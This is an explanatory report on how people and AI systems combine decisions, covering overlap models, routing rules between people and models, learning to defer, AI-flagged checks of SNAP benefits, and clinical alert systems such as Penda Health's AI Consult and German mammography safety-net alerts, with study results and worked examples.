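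- Most of the experiments never told people whether their answers had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same studies and found tentatively better results in those that gave such feedback.

The age of the AI does not seem to explain the pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis of generative AI covered an almost entirely different set of studies, and they again found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two was stronger alone. Combinations did better when the person and the machine handled separate parts of the task, though this was a correlation across experiments and other differences between the experiments could explain it.

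### When both have the same information

People and machines often make the same mistakes because they look at the same evidence. If a program reads the same X-ray as the radiologist, a blurred image can mislead both. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models how this affects a person who receives a machine's advice, and defines overlap as the share of the machine's information that the person already has. The modeled person treats the machine as an independent second opinion, and so counts the shared evidence twice.

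The model measures ability as precision, which is higher when errors are smaller. Let P be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, H that of the person's own information, M that of the machine's, and λ the overlap. With T = P + H + M, the advised person's expected squared error is

1/T + 2λM/T².

The first term is the error the person would have if the two opinions really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The person alone has an error of 1/(P + H), and the machine alone 1/(P + M). Setting P and H to 1 and comparing the three errors gives the range of machine ability in which the advised person does better than either alone:

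| Overlap | Machine ability at which combining is best (person = 1) |
|---:|---:|
| 25% | up to 2.56 |
| 50% | up to 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 to 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 to 1.06 |
| 75% or more | none |

As the overlap grows, the range shrinks from both ends. At 70% overlap, advice from a machine half as able as the person makes the person slightly worse, because it adds little new information and makes them overconfident in what they already knew. At 75% or more, whichever of the two is better should decide alone.

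The harm in this model comes from people double counting the information they share with the machine. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse with the machine than without it. The exact thresholds therefore apply to advice given to people who double count, and they don't carry over to a machine that reverses decisions by a fixed rule. Overlap still limits such a machine, because it has less to add when it has only the information the person has.

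A second judgment can be very valuable if its errors are independent of the first's. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one has examined the patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

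Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as models improve, unless the machine gets new kinds of information. This suggests that adding a source the person doesn't use may help more than using a better model on the same file. For example, a prescription checker could look up what other clinics have prescribed to the patient.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone who does not know how accurate the machine is on a new task. They show that using its output is guaranteed to help if the output tracks the truth to at least a known minimum degree and the machine's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from the person's. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee holds only when the machine performs well enough, and the person poorly enough, to offset that overlap.

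Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on a benchmark of real-world events and 0.22 on predictions of social science results (1 would mean the errors rose and fell together exactly). They also tried prompts that asked the models to argue against the obvious answer or to look for what others had missed, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative. Designers therefore can't rely on prompting alone to make a model's mistakes differ from people's.

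### What stronger models do to the opportunity

The share of cases where only the person is right cannot exceed the machine's error rate. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini scored 98.3% on a set of short factual questions. People could therefore add at most 1.7 points, and the researchers dropped that set from the routing experiments. Shi and colleagues accepted only tasks on which their screening models scored below 70%. Their 12.7% therefore describes tasks chosen to leave room for improvement, and it would be a mistake to expect as much elsewhere.

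In Amin and colleagues' model, the machine alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people get no better at using it. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" because people change too. In the fact-checking study, showing raters the search results and evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, at first raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. As the raters gained practice, this help stopped making a difference, and help that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful.

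Jain and colleagues nevertheless treat complementarity as a goal for what they call amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that outperform those people. One reason to keep people involved is that, as Xu and colleagues note, an AI supervisor may share the blind spots of the system it is checking. Shi and colleagues have some evidence for this. On their tasks, a group of ordinary people complemented a model better than a second model did. The errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for people paired with a model, and the ceiling was 74.9% for the two models together, compared with 78.1–79.1% for a model and people.

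A small opportunity for a person to correct the machine can also be worth keeping if the few cases involved are serious. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about radiology and bail, where a rare error can be very harmful. A person who corrects the machine in one case out of 200 adds only half a percentage point of accuracy, but if those cases are cancers the machine missed, the hospital has good reason to keep using that person's judgement.

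An old table may be wrong for a new model. The new model may have learned to handle cases that only doctors used to get right, or it may fail on cases that the old one handled well. A hospital that changes its model should run the new one silently on recent cases and make a new table before letting it block or reverse doctors' decisions.

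## Dividing cases between people and the machine

Routing by the machine's confidence fails when the cases that are hard for the machine are just as hard for people. A better rule compares how often the machine and a person would each be right on the same kind of case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out such a rule and tested it on about 3,500 people. The paper's August 2026 version also estimates how the division of cases changes with a much stronger model.

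### The rule

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an insurance claim is payable. The machine gives each claim a score x, its probability that the answer is yes. The scores have to be calibrated, which means that about 80% of the claims scored 0.8 really are payable. A machine deciding alone says yes when x is above 0.5 and no when it is below, so its chance of being right is

max(x, 1 − x),

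the larger of the two numbers. It has an 80% chance of being right on a claim scored 0.8, and also on one scored 0.2.

V(x) is the share of cases with score x that people get right when they see the score and use whatever else they know. To measure it, a designer shows people scored cases with known answers and counts the correct decisions at each score. The machine should decide the cases where max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x), and people should decide the rest.

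Here are three invented claims:

| Claim | Score x | Machine's decision | Machine right | People right, V(x) | Who decides |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 0.95 | Pay | 95% | 88% | Machine |
| B | 0.55 | Pay | 55% | 70% | Person |
| C | 0.25 | Refuse | 75% | 72% | Machine |

People are much better at claims like A than at claims like B, but the rule assigns them claims like B because they do better than the machine on those.

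A person who weighed the machine's score correctly would never do worse than the machine, since she could always copy its answer. So automation improves accuracy only where people misuse the score, though it can also save their time.

If a review system uses the machine's answer as the final one on claims like A and C, the effect is the same as automating them. But people in such a system decide before they see the score, so the designer should measure their accuracy without the score and use that in place of V(x).

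The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they learn from the machine, not on how the machine words or calculates it. A designer can therefore measure one curve, V, which gives people's accuracy at each probability, and use it to predict the results of untried policies. If a system tells people only that a batch of claims has an average score of 0.6, for example, their predicted accuracy on the batch is V(0.6). The shape of the curve also determines how much to tell them. If it is bowl-shaped (convex), people do best with exact scores. If people stop making an effort when the machine reports high confidence, the curve can bend the other way, and hiding some of the detail may then work better.

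### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 people in the US each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

People who saw the machine's score were right 73.5% of the time, and copying the machine would have given 73.3%. Despite the similar averages, their accuracy differed greatly from the machine's at particular scores. When the score was 0.5, the machine's answer was no better than a guess, and people got 62% right. When the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than the machine.

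Agarwal and colleagues used this curve to design several policies and predict their results. In September 2024 they tested five policies on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy. When participants didn't see individual scores, they knew only what share of the statements in front of them were true on average.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
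|---|---:|---:|
| Machine decides confident cases, people see the score on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Machine decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three score levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the score | 67.3% | 68.9% |

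Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points. The largest miss was for people without scores, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements GPT-4o was sure about were also a little easier for people.

The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points, about as much as routing gained in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study. Showing people the score on the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. This suggests that people in a review system can make their initial decisions without seeing the machine's output and lose very little accuracy. The score is much more useful if a rule requires people to make every decision. In that setting, it raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, and a three-level signal worked about as well as the exact number.

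A review system can also use the person's decision, which the automated part of these policies did not have. A formula fitted to combine participants' stated probabilities with the machine's reached 75.3%, barely above the best policy's 74.9%. On this task, considering the person's answer before overriding it would have improved the result very little.

### Why people did worse than the score in front of them

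People may underuse a score because they trust the machine too little or themselves too much. To separate these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how good people's own information was from the participants who saw no scores. They then calculated how someone who weighed everything correctly would have combined that information with the score.

Participants' overconfidence was the main problem. Correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points out of a possible 2.2, while correcting their distrust of the machine would have added only 0.1. The raw answers also suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. This breakdown relies on more assumptions than the comparison of policies, and the researchers did not preregister it. But if it is right, telling overconfident people that the machine is accurate won't help much,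 though showing them their own error rate might.

Participants also put in less effort when the machine was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement scored 1 than on one scored 0.5. This did little harm overall, but on statements scored below 0.25, their own information pointed to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

A designer could exaggerate the scores so that people take more notice, for example by showing 100% whenever the real figure is at least 75%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this would give 74.7% accuracy if people never realized the scores were inflated, compared with 73.5% for honest scores. Once people learned what the inflated scores really meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%.

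### What a stronger model leaves for people

Researchers can apply the same curve to a new model's scores without running another experiment on people. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, with web search enabled. They used a sample of 5,000 statements, so the GPT-4o figures differ slightly from those above.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|
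| Machine decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mix | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people in the best mix | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best mix's lead over full automation shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.4, before rounding. People still get about one case in seven, but most of those cases have scores near the edge of the range where people are more accurate than the machine, so people's advantage on them is small. By these figures, people would have to judge roughly 35 statements for each additional correct answer, compared with 20 when the machine was GPT-4o. An agency might reasonably decide that this isn't worth paying for. Giving people the final say on everything would be worse still and would lower accuracy by more than three points.

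This estimate assumes that people who see a score of 0.6 from Sol will do as well as people who saw 0.6 from GPT-4o. They may do worse if the statements that still get uncertain scores from a strong model are unusually hard. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found the answer key wrong or ambiguous in 12, so Sol is probably more accurate than the table shows.

### The radiology experiment

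Experts also misuse a machine's scores, though somewhat differently. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, first published in 2023 and revised in August 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, with or without an AI system's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The average judgement of five chest specialists served as the right answer. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 system that used only the X-ray.

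CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their performance on average. They did take the AI's probabilities into account, since the gap between those and their own shrank by 18%. Seeing them improved the radiologists' performance when the AI's prediction that a disease was absent was confident, but worsened it when the prediction was uncertain. The clinical history reduced the radiologists' error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

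The radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its reading as independent of their own even though both came from the same X-ray, the double counting that Amin and colleagues model. In a standard model of how people combine evidence, where 1 is the correct weight, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88. In a similar model, the fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence 0.8 and their own 1.6. In the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it.

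The radiology team then calculated who should read each X-ray for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and treated a false alarm as half as costly as a missed finding. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is so costly that the price of radiologists' time hardly matters, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. Unlike the fact-checking team, these researchers did not test their division on people.

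The results of both experiments support giving each case to either the person or the machine rather than having them work on it together. RSNA (2025), a radiology society, reported that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the radiology study's authors, and the physician Eric Topol had made a similar argument in an editorial calling for clearly separate roles. Showing an uncertain score made little difference to the fact-checkers' performance but harmed the radiologists', so a hospital has more reason than a fact-checking organisation to hide such scores. A newer system that also reads the clinical history might leave radiologists a smaller share of the cases.

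### Bad scores and costly mistakes

If the scores are not calibrated, the rule can assign cases to the wrong party. Suppose a system scores a group of claims at 0.9 when only 70% of them are payable, and people get 80% of them right. Because 90% is higher than 80%, the rule automates the claims, and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 70%.

Agarwal and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o by sorting its raw scores into 200 bins and replacing each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. An insurer can do the same with past claims if it knows the right answers, and should recalibrate when the model or the mix of claims changes. A bail court can't do it properly, because of the selective labels problem.

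The simple rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In the invented example, the machine got claim C because it was right 75% of the time and people 72%. Out of 100 claims like C, 25 are payable, and the machine refuses them all. Say that people wrongly refuse 6 and wrongly pay 22, and that a wrongful refusal does five times the harm of a wrongful payment. The total harm is then:

- 125 units if the machine refuses all 100
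- 75 if it pays all 100
- 52 if people decide

Claims like C should therefore go to people, even though people make more mistakes on them. The designer can still use the method, but has to compare expected harm instead of accuracy.

Rare mistakes are hard to measure as well as harmful. Among 500 patients with a calibrated score of 0.01, about five are ill, which is too few to show whether doctors would have caught them. The radiology experiment had the same problem with high scores, because too few patients had AI scores above 0.8 to reliably estimate how well either the radiologists or the AI did on them.

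### When people's accuracy changes

Learning to defer is a family of methods in which an algorithm learns to divide the cases itself. It trains on past cases that include both the right answer and a person's decision, and learns both to answer the question and to predict from a case's contents whether the person would get it right. It then hands a case to the person when their chance of being right is at least as high as its own. This can be more precise than using V(x), which is an average over all cases with the same score. For example, two claims might both score 0.7, but people might do much better on the one that depends on a doctor's letter.

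The standard method for learning when to defer to a person assumes that the person's accuracy on a given kind of case never changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. An algorithm trained on their early readings would send them too many cases by late morning.

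Several newer methods try to allow for such changes:

- Mou and colleagues give the algorithm a running record of whether the person's recent decisions were right. That requires someone to check those decisions soon after the person makes them.
- Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, treat every case sent to a person as adding to their fatigue, so the algorithm has to consider how a referral now will affect their accuracy later.
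- *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts whose accuracy and availability both change.

The first two teams tested their methods on simulated people, whose accuracy followed curves that the researchers had chosen or taken from earlier data. The new methods did better than the standard ones in these simulations, but a hospital can't tell from this how well they would track a temporary drop in a real radiologist's accuracy.

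People also adjust to the cases they are given. In the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues consider a policy in which the machine marks every statement scored above 0.58 as true and leaves the rest to people, without scores. If people judged those remaining statements as they did in the full mix, they would get 61.2% right. The V(x) method predicts 65.3%, because people who know that the likely true statements have gone will expect more of the rest to be false. The experiment did not test this policy, and people in a real office might take a while to notice the change in the mix.

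A case handler who receives only difficult claims may tire sooner and may gradually lose skill at the kinds of claim the machine now handles. The designer should therefore measure people's accuracy again after they have worked with the new caseload for some time.

### Dividing the checks on food benefits

An agency that wants a person to confirm every correction has to choose which decisions its staff should check and where a machine should direct their attention. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this choice for SNAP, the US food-assistance program. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their overpayments and underpayments together reach 6% of the total. Some states could owe more than a billion dollars a year.

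One way to reduce errors is for an experienced member of staff to check a caseworker's decision before the money goes out. The simulation, from November 2026, used federal audit records to compare three ways of directing those checks:

- In ordinary review, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and staff search the riskiest ones.
- In AI-flagged review, a language model reads every file and points to specific discrepancies, which staff confirm or dismiss.
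- In the mixed approach, staff check the AI's flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases that have no flags.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the mix brought 26 below that level, ordinary review 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where both the mix and ordinary review succeeded, ordinary review typically cost about seven times as much.

Checking AI flags alone was not enough in some states, because a model reading the file can detect a wage copied wrongly from a payslip but not a job the applicant never mentioned. In California it was enough, and ordinary review needed about ten times as much staff time to reach the same target. In Massachusetts, the error rate was still above 6% after staff had fixed every error the AI could detect.

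Chohlas-Wood assumed how well the AI would perform instead of testing a real language model. He assumed that it would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be genuine. He also assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. On those figures, an hour spent checking flags corrects between seven and eight errors, while an hour of ordinary checks corrects at most three, even if every part checked contains an error. Much of the saving therefore follows from the assumptions, although the mix remained cheaper in most places when he varied them one at a time.

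The mix also has an avoidable weakness, which is that staff who check a flagged case don't look for errors beyond the flag. This is one reason the District of Columbia stayed above the threshold. AI flags alone could bring between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below 6%, depending on which kinds of error the AI could detect. Before buying a system, a state could test what it can detect by running it on the original files of cases that auditors have already examined and counting how many of the known errors it flags.

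## Alerts that the decision-maker can dismiss

A dismissible alert is the mildest form of review that can still change a decision. It does limited harm when the decision-maker recognises that it is wrong, but a correct alert helps only if they read it and act on it. Whether people act on alerts depends partly on when the check runs, what triggers an alert, how serious a problem must be before the alert interrupts them, and what they have to do to dismiss it.

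AI Consult, the language-model tool in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, is a good case to study because researchers have published its design history and a randomised trial of it. Its users are clinical officers, who train for three years plus an internship and see most patients without a doctor.

### How AI Consult checks a visit

The first version of Penda's decision support tool, from February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's staff audited 100 of the tool's answers and found none unsafe, but also found many cases where clinicians had not acted on correct advice, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

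The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit automatically. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the notes as the clinician completes each stage, from the first complaint to the treatment plan, and returns one of three colours:

- Green means no concern and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern and appears as a pop-up. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but does not have to change anything.

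OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis but left out the anaemia shown by a blood test. The clinician added it after an alert. Yellow alerts can matter just as much. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. His heart rate was high, and a yellow alert, which the design let her ignore, prompted her to check his heart. She heard a sign of a heart defect that a specialist later confirmed.

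Penda settled on the three colours through testing. An early version had only red pop-ups, so it could not flag a moderate problem without interrupting the clinician. It also showed nothing when it found no problem, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

### Running the check while the decision is still open

Penda first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient, and it was awkward to take them back. The check now runs when the clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis, after typing in it.

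Earlier checks may run on unfinished notes. In testing, a red alert about one stage could appear while the clinician was typing notes for the next. Acknowledging the alert counted as leaving the field, so the system checked the half-written notes and often raised another red alert. Penda's engineers fixed this by changing what triggers a check.

A well-timed check is useless if its result arrives late. When Penda introduced the tool in its clinics, running many checks at once slowed it down, and engineers had to rebuild part of the software to get the average response below three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. No software setting could fix that, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

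Alerts can also reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that reminded doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. It fired if doctors opened the medication list before the pharmacists had done their part. Another alert, meant for staff admitting patients to hospital, appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record.

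### Why rare conditions produce mostly false alerts

Penda set AI Consult's thresholds by putting examples of red, yellow and green cases in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs got a red alert, because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and diagnose patients. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to change their note-taking too much, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. According to OpenAI, the tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

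Even a fairly accurate system produces mostly false alerts when the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose a system detects 90% of patients with a condition that the doctor has missed, and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The results for 10,000 patients depend on how common the missed condition is:

| Patients with the missed condition | Genuine alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are genuine |
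|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

In general, if p is the share of patients with the missed condition, s the share of them that the system flags, and f the share of other patients it flags,

share of alerts that are genuine = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

A system that reviews a doctor's decisions has a smaller p than one that works alone, because the doctor has already found most of the obvious cases and only a few remain for the alert to catch.

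A stricter threshold cuts false alerts but misses more patients. In the last row, a threshold that detects 60% of missed cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of other patients would give 6 genuine alerts and 50 false ones. That is three fewer genuine alerts, but the doctors see 56 alerts in total instead of 509. If they act on 80% of genuine alerts when they see few alerts overall, and on 40% when they see many, the stricter system corrects about five mistakes and the more sensitive one fewer than four. These percentages are invented, but they show how alert fatigue can make a more sensitive system less useful.

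The right threshold can also change from place to place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI silently at 12 UK sites, the data differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed resetting. This is another reason for a hospital to start with silent logging.

### The safety net in German breast screening

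About 6 in 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied an AI system at 12 German sites in the PRAIM project. Two radiologists read each scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

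The system's "safety net" stays silent while a radiologist reads the scan. If the radiologist marks it as unsuspicious and the AI considers it highly suspicious, an alert appears, with the suspicious area marked on the image. The radiologist can accept the alert or reject it and keep the original reading. The developers set the threshold so that about 1.5% of scans would exceed it. Among the 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the system, the results were:

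| Stage | Number of women |
|---|---:|
| AI score above the threshold | 3,959 |
| Alert shown after a radiologist passed the scan | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Diagnosed with cancer | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, which is a good yield for such a rare condition. The alerts also took up radiologists' time and led to 337 recalls of women who turned out not to have cancer. About 38% of the recalls that followed an accepted alert led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group.

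Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may overstate the safety net's contribution, because a second radiologist also read each scan and could have caught some of them. And 61 of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become dangerous. On the other hand, nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. This is another case of the selective labels problem, because a woman whose alert is rejected usually gets no further tests.

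Radiologists may be too quick to reject AI flags. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports on a trial of 54,991 women in which a group discussion followed every flag. Radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women whom a colleague had flagged and 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Among the women recalled, cancer was found in 3.4% of those flagged by a colleague and 22% of those flagged only by the AI. Part of that gap could exist because the group recalled only the AI cases that looked most worrying.

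Overall, PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, with a similar recall rate. The comparison was not randomised, because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it mainly for scans the AI had already tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for this.

That "normal" tag also makes it harder to judge how much credit the safety net deserves. The tag appears before the radiologist reads the scan, so it is advice, and radiologists read tagged scans in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for scans with neither a tag nor a safety-net alert. An eye-tracking study reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) suggests that an all-clear from an AI can make radiologists search an image less thoroughly. An alert that appears only after the first reading avoids much of this risk, as long as radiologists do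 not start to rely on it.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Mistakes in primary care are far more common than missed cancers in screening, so AI Consult can interrupt more often without most of its alerts being false. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* tested it from January to April 2025 in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, the tool ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

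After a one-month introduction, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. During the introductory month, they made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could easily have been chance.

The silent logs help explain the difference. Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one stage was still red. At the start, this was 35–40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then made the tool more reliable, had respected colleagues coach its users, and told each clinician how their rate compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. A hospital that installs similar software without the coaching should not expect the same reduction in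 errors.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any stage was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. So the clinicians with the tool made fewer initial mistakes and corrected more of the ones they made. But some of the improvement may have been in what they wrote. Language models found larger reductions in mistakes than doctors did when grading the same notes, and the researchers suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate highly.

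The study and the tool had other weaknesses. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. The doctors still found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the last treatment check was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The median visit also took longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes).

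The study found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda had answers from fewer than four in ten patients.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on patients more directly. The trial ran from April to July 2025 in 16 Penda clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Half the officers had AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which officers had the tool.

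Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). But after adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That interval is consistent with anything from a large reduction to a small increase. Michigan Public reported the result as a 23% decrease in failures, although the AI group had eight more failures than the comparison group.

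Raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions when the groups have different shares of their patients in high-risk clinics. In this invented example, the tool helps in both clinics:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 failures in 1,000 (1.0%) | 36 in 3,000 (1.2%) |
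| Both clinics | 100 failures in 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 in 4,000 (1.9%) |

The AI group does worse overall only because most of its patients came from the clinic with sicker people. Adjustment removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic.

Something similar probably happened in Kenya. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but they randomised clinicians, and the two groups' patients were very unevenly distributed across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted ratio is therefore the fairer comparison, but it does not show that the tool prevented treatment failures.

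The trial was too small to settle whether the tool reduces failures. Its planners chose a sample that could detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that clinicians can ignore. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

### Better notes without clearly healthier patients

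The doctors on the trial's panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult as without it. There are several reasons why this might not have made patients measurably healthier.

Notes are an imperfect record of care. A clinician who examines a child's ears and writes nothing down gets a lower rating than one who records the same examination, but the child is no worse off. The researchers found little change in the specific treatments they looked at. For example, 76% of feverish patients in the AI group and 79% in the comparison group received antibiotics, and there was no clear difference in how often clinicians diagnosed or treated high blood pressure.

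Another reason is that most patients in primary care recover anyway. About 98% had no treatment failure, so many of the mistakes the tool corrected would not have led to treatment failure within two weeks. A missed diagnosis of high blood pressure, for example, might cause harm years later.

Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines looked for care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been happier when they got medicine they wanted but didn't need. If so, a tool that prevented needless prescriptions could appear to make care worse.

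### What clinicians did with correct advice

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these responses unjustified.

Most of the unjustified responses, at least 484 of 716, came from clinicians who had followed at least part of the advice, because clinicians rejected it outright in only 232 cases. Few of those 484 can have resulted from following bad advice, since the panel faulted the advice in only 42 alerts. In most of them, the clinician probably fixed one problem and left another. A clinic that counts only dismissed alerts would miss these partial corrections.

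Safe advice is not always worth following, so the figures are weaker support for giving the machine more authority than they seem. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they were seldom wrong. The panel's experts also had to see the machine's advice to judge the response, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it. If clinicians had been forced to obey every red alert, they would have followed unsafe or inappropriate advice about one time in 24.

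### Override rates and the effort of dismissing

Doctors may override more than 90% of drug alerts, but that alone doesn't prove alert fatigue. If nine in ten alerts are false, a doctor who dismisses 90% of them may be making no mistakes. To detect fatigue, a hospital has to check whether doctors become less likely to act on *correct* alerts as the number of alerts grows. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a UK study that compared nurses who saw more than 20 alerts per shift with nurses who saw fewer than 10. The nurses who saw more alerts dismissed more of them and reported a greater loss of vigilance. Some of the data were self-reported, though, and busier wards may differ in other ways.

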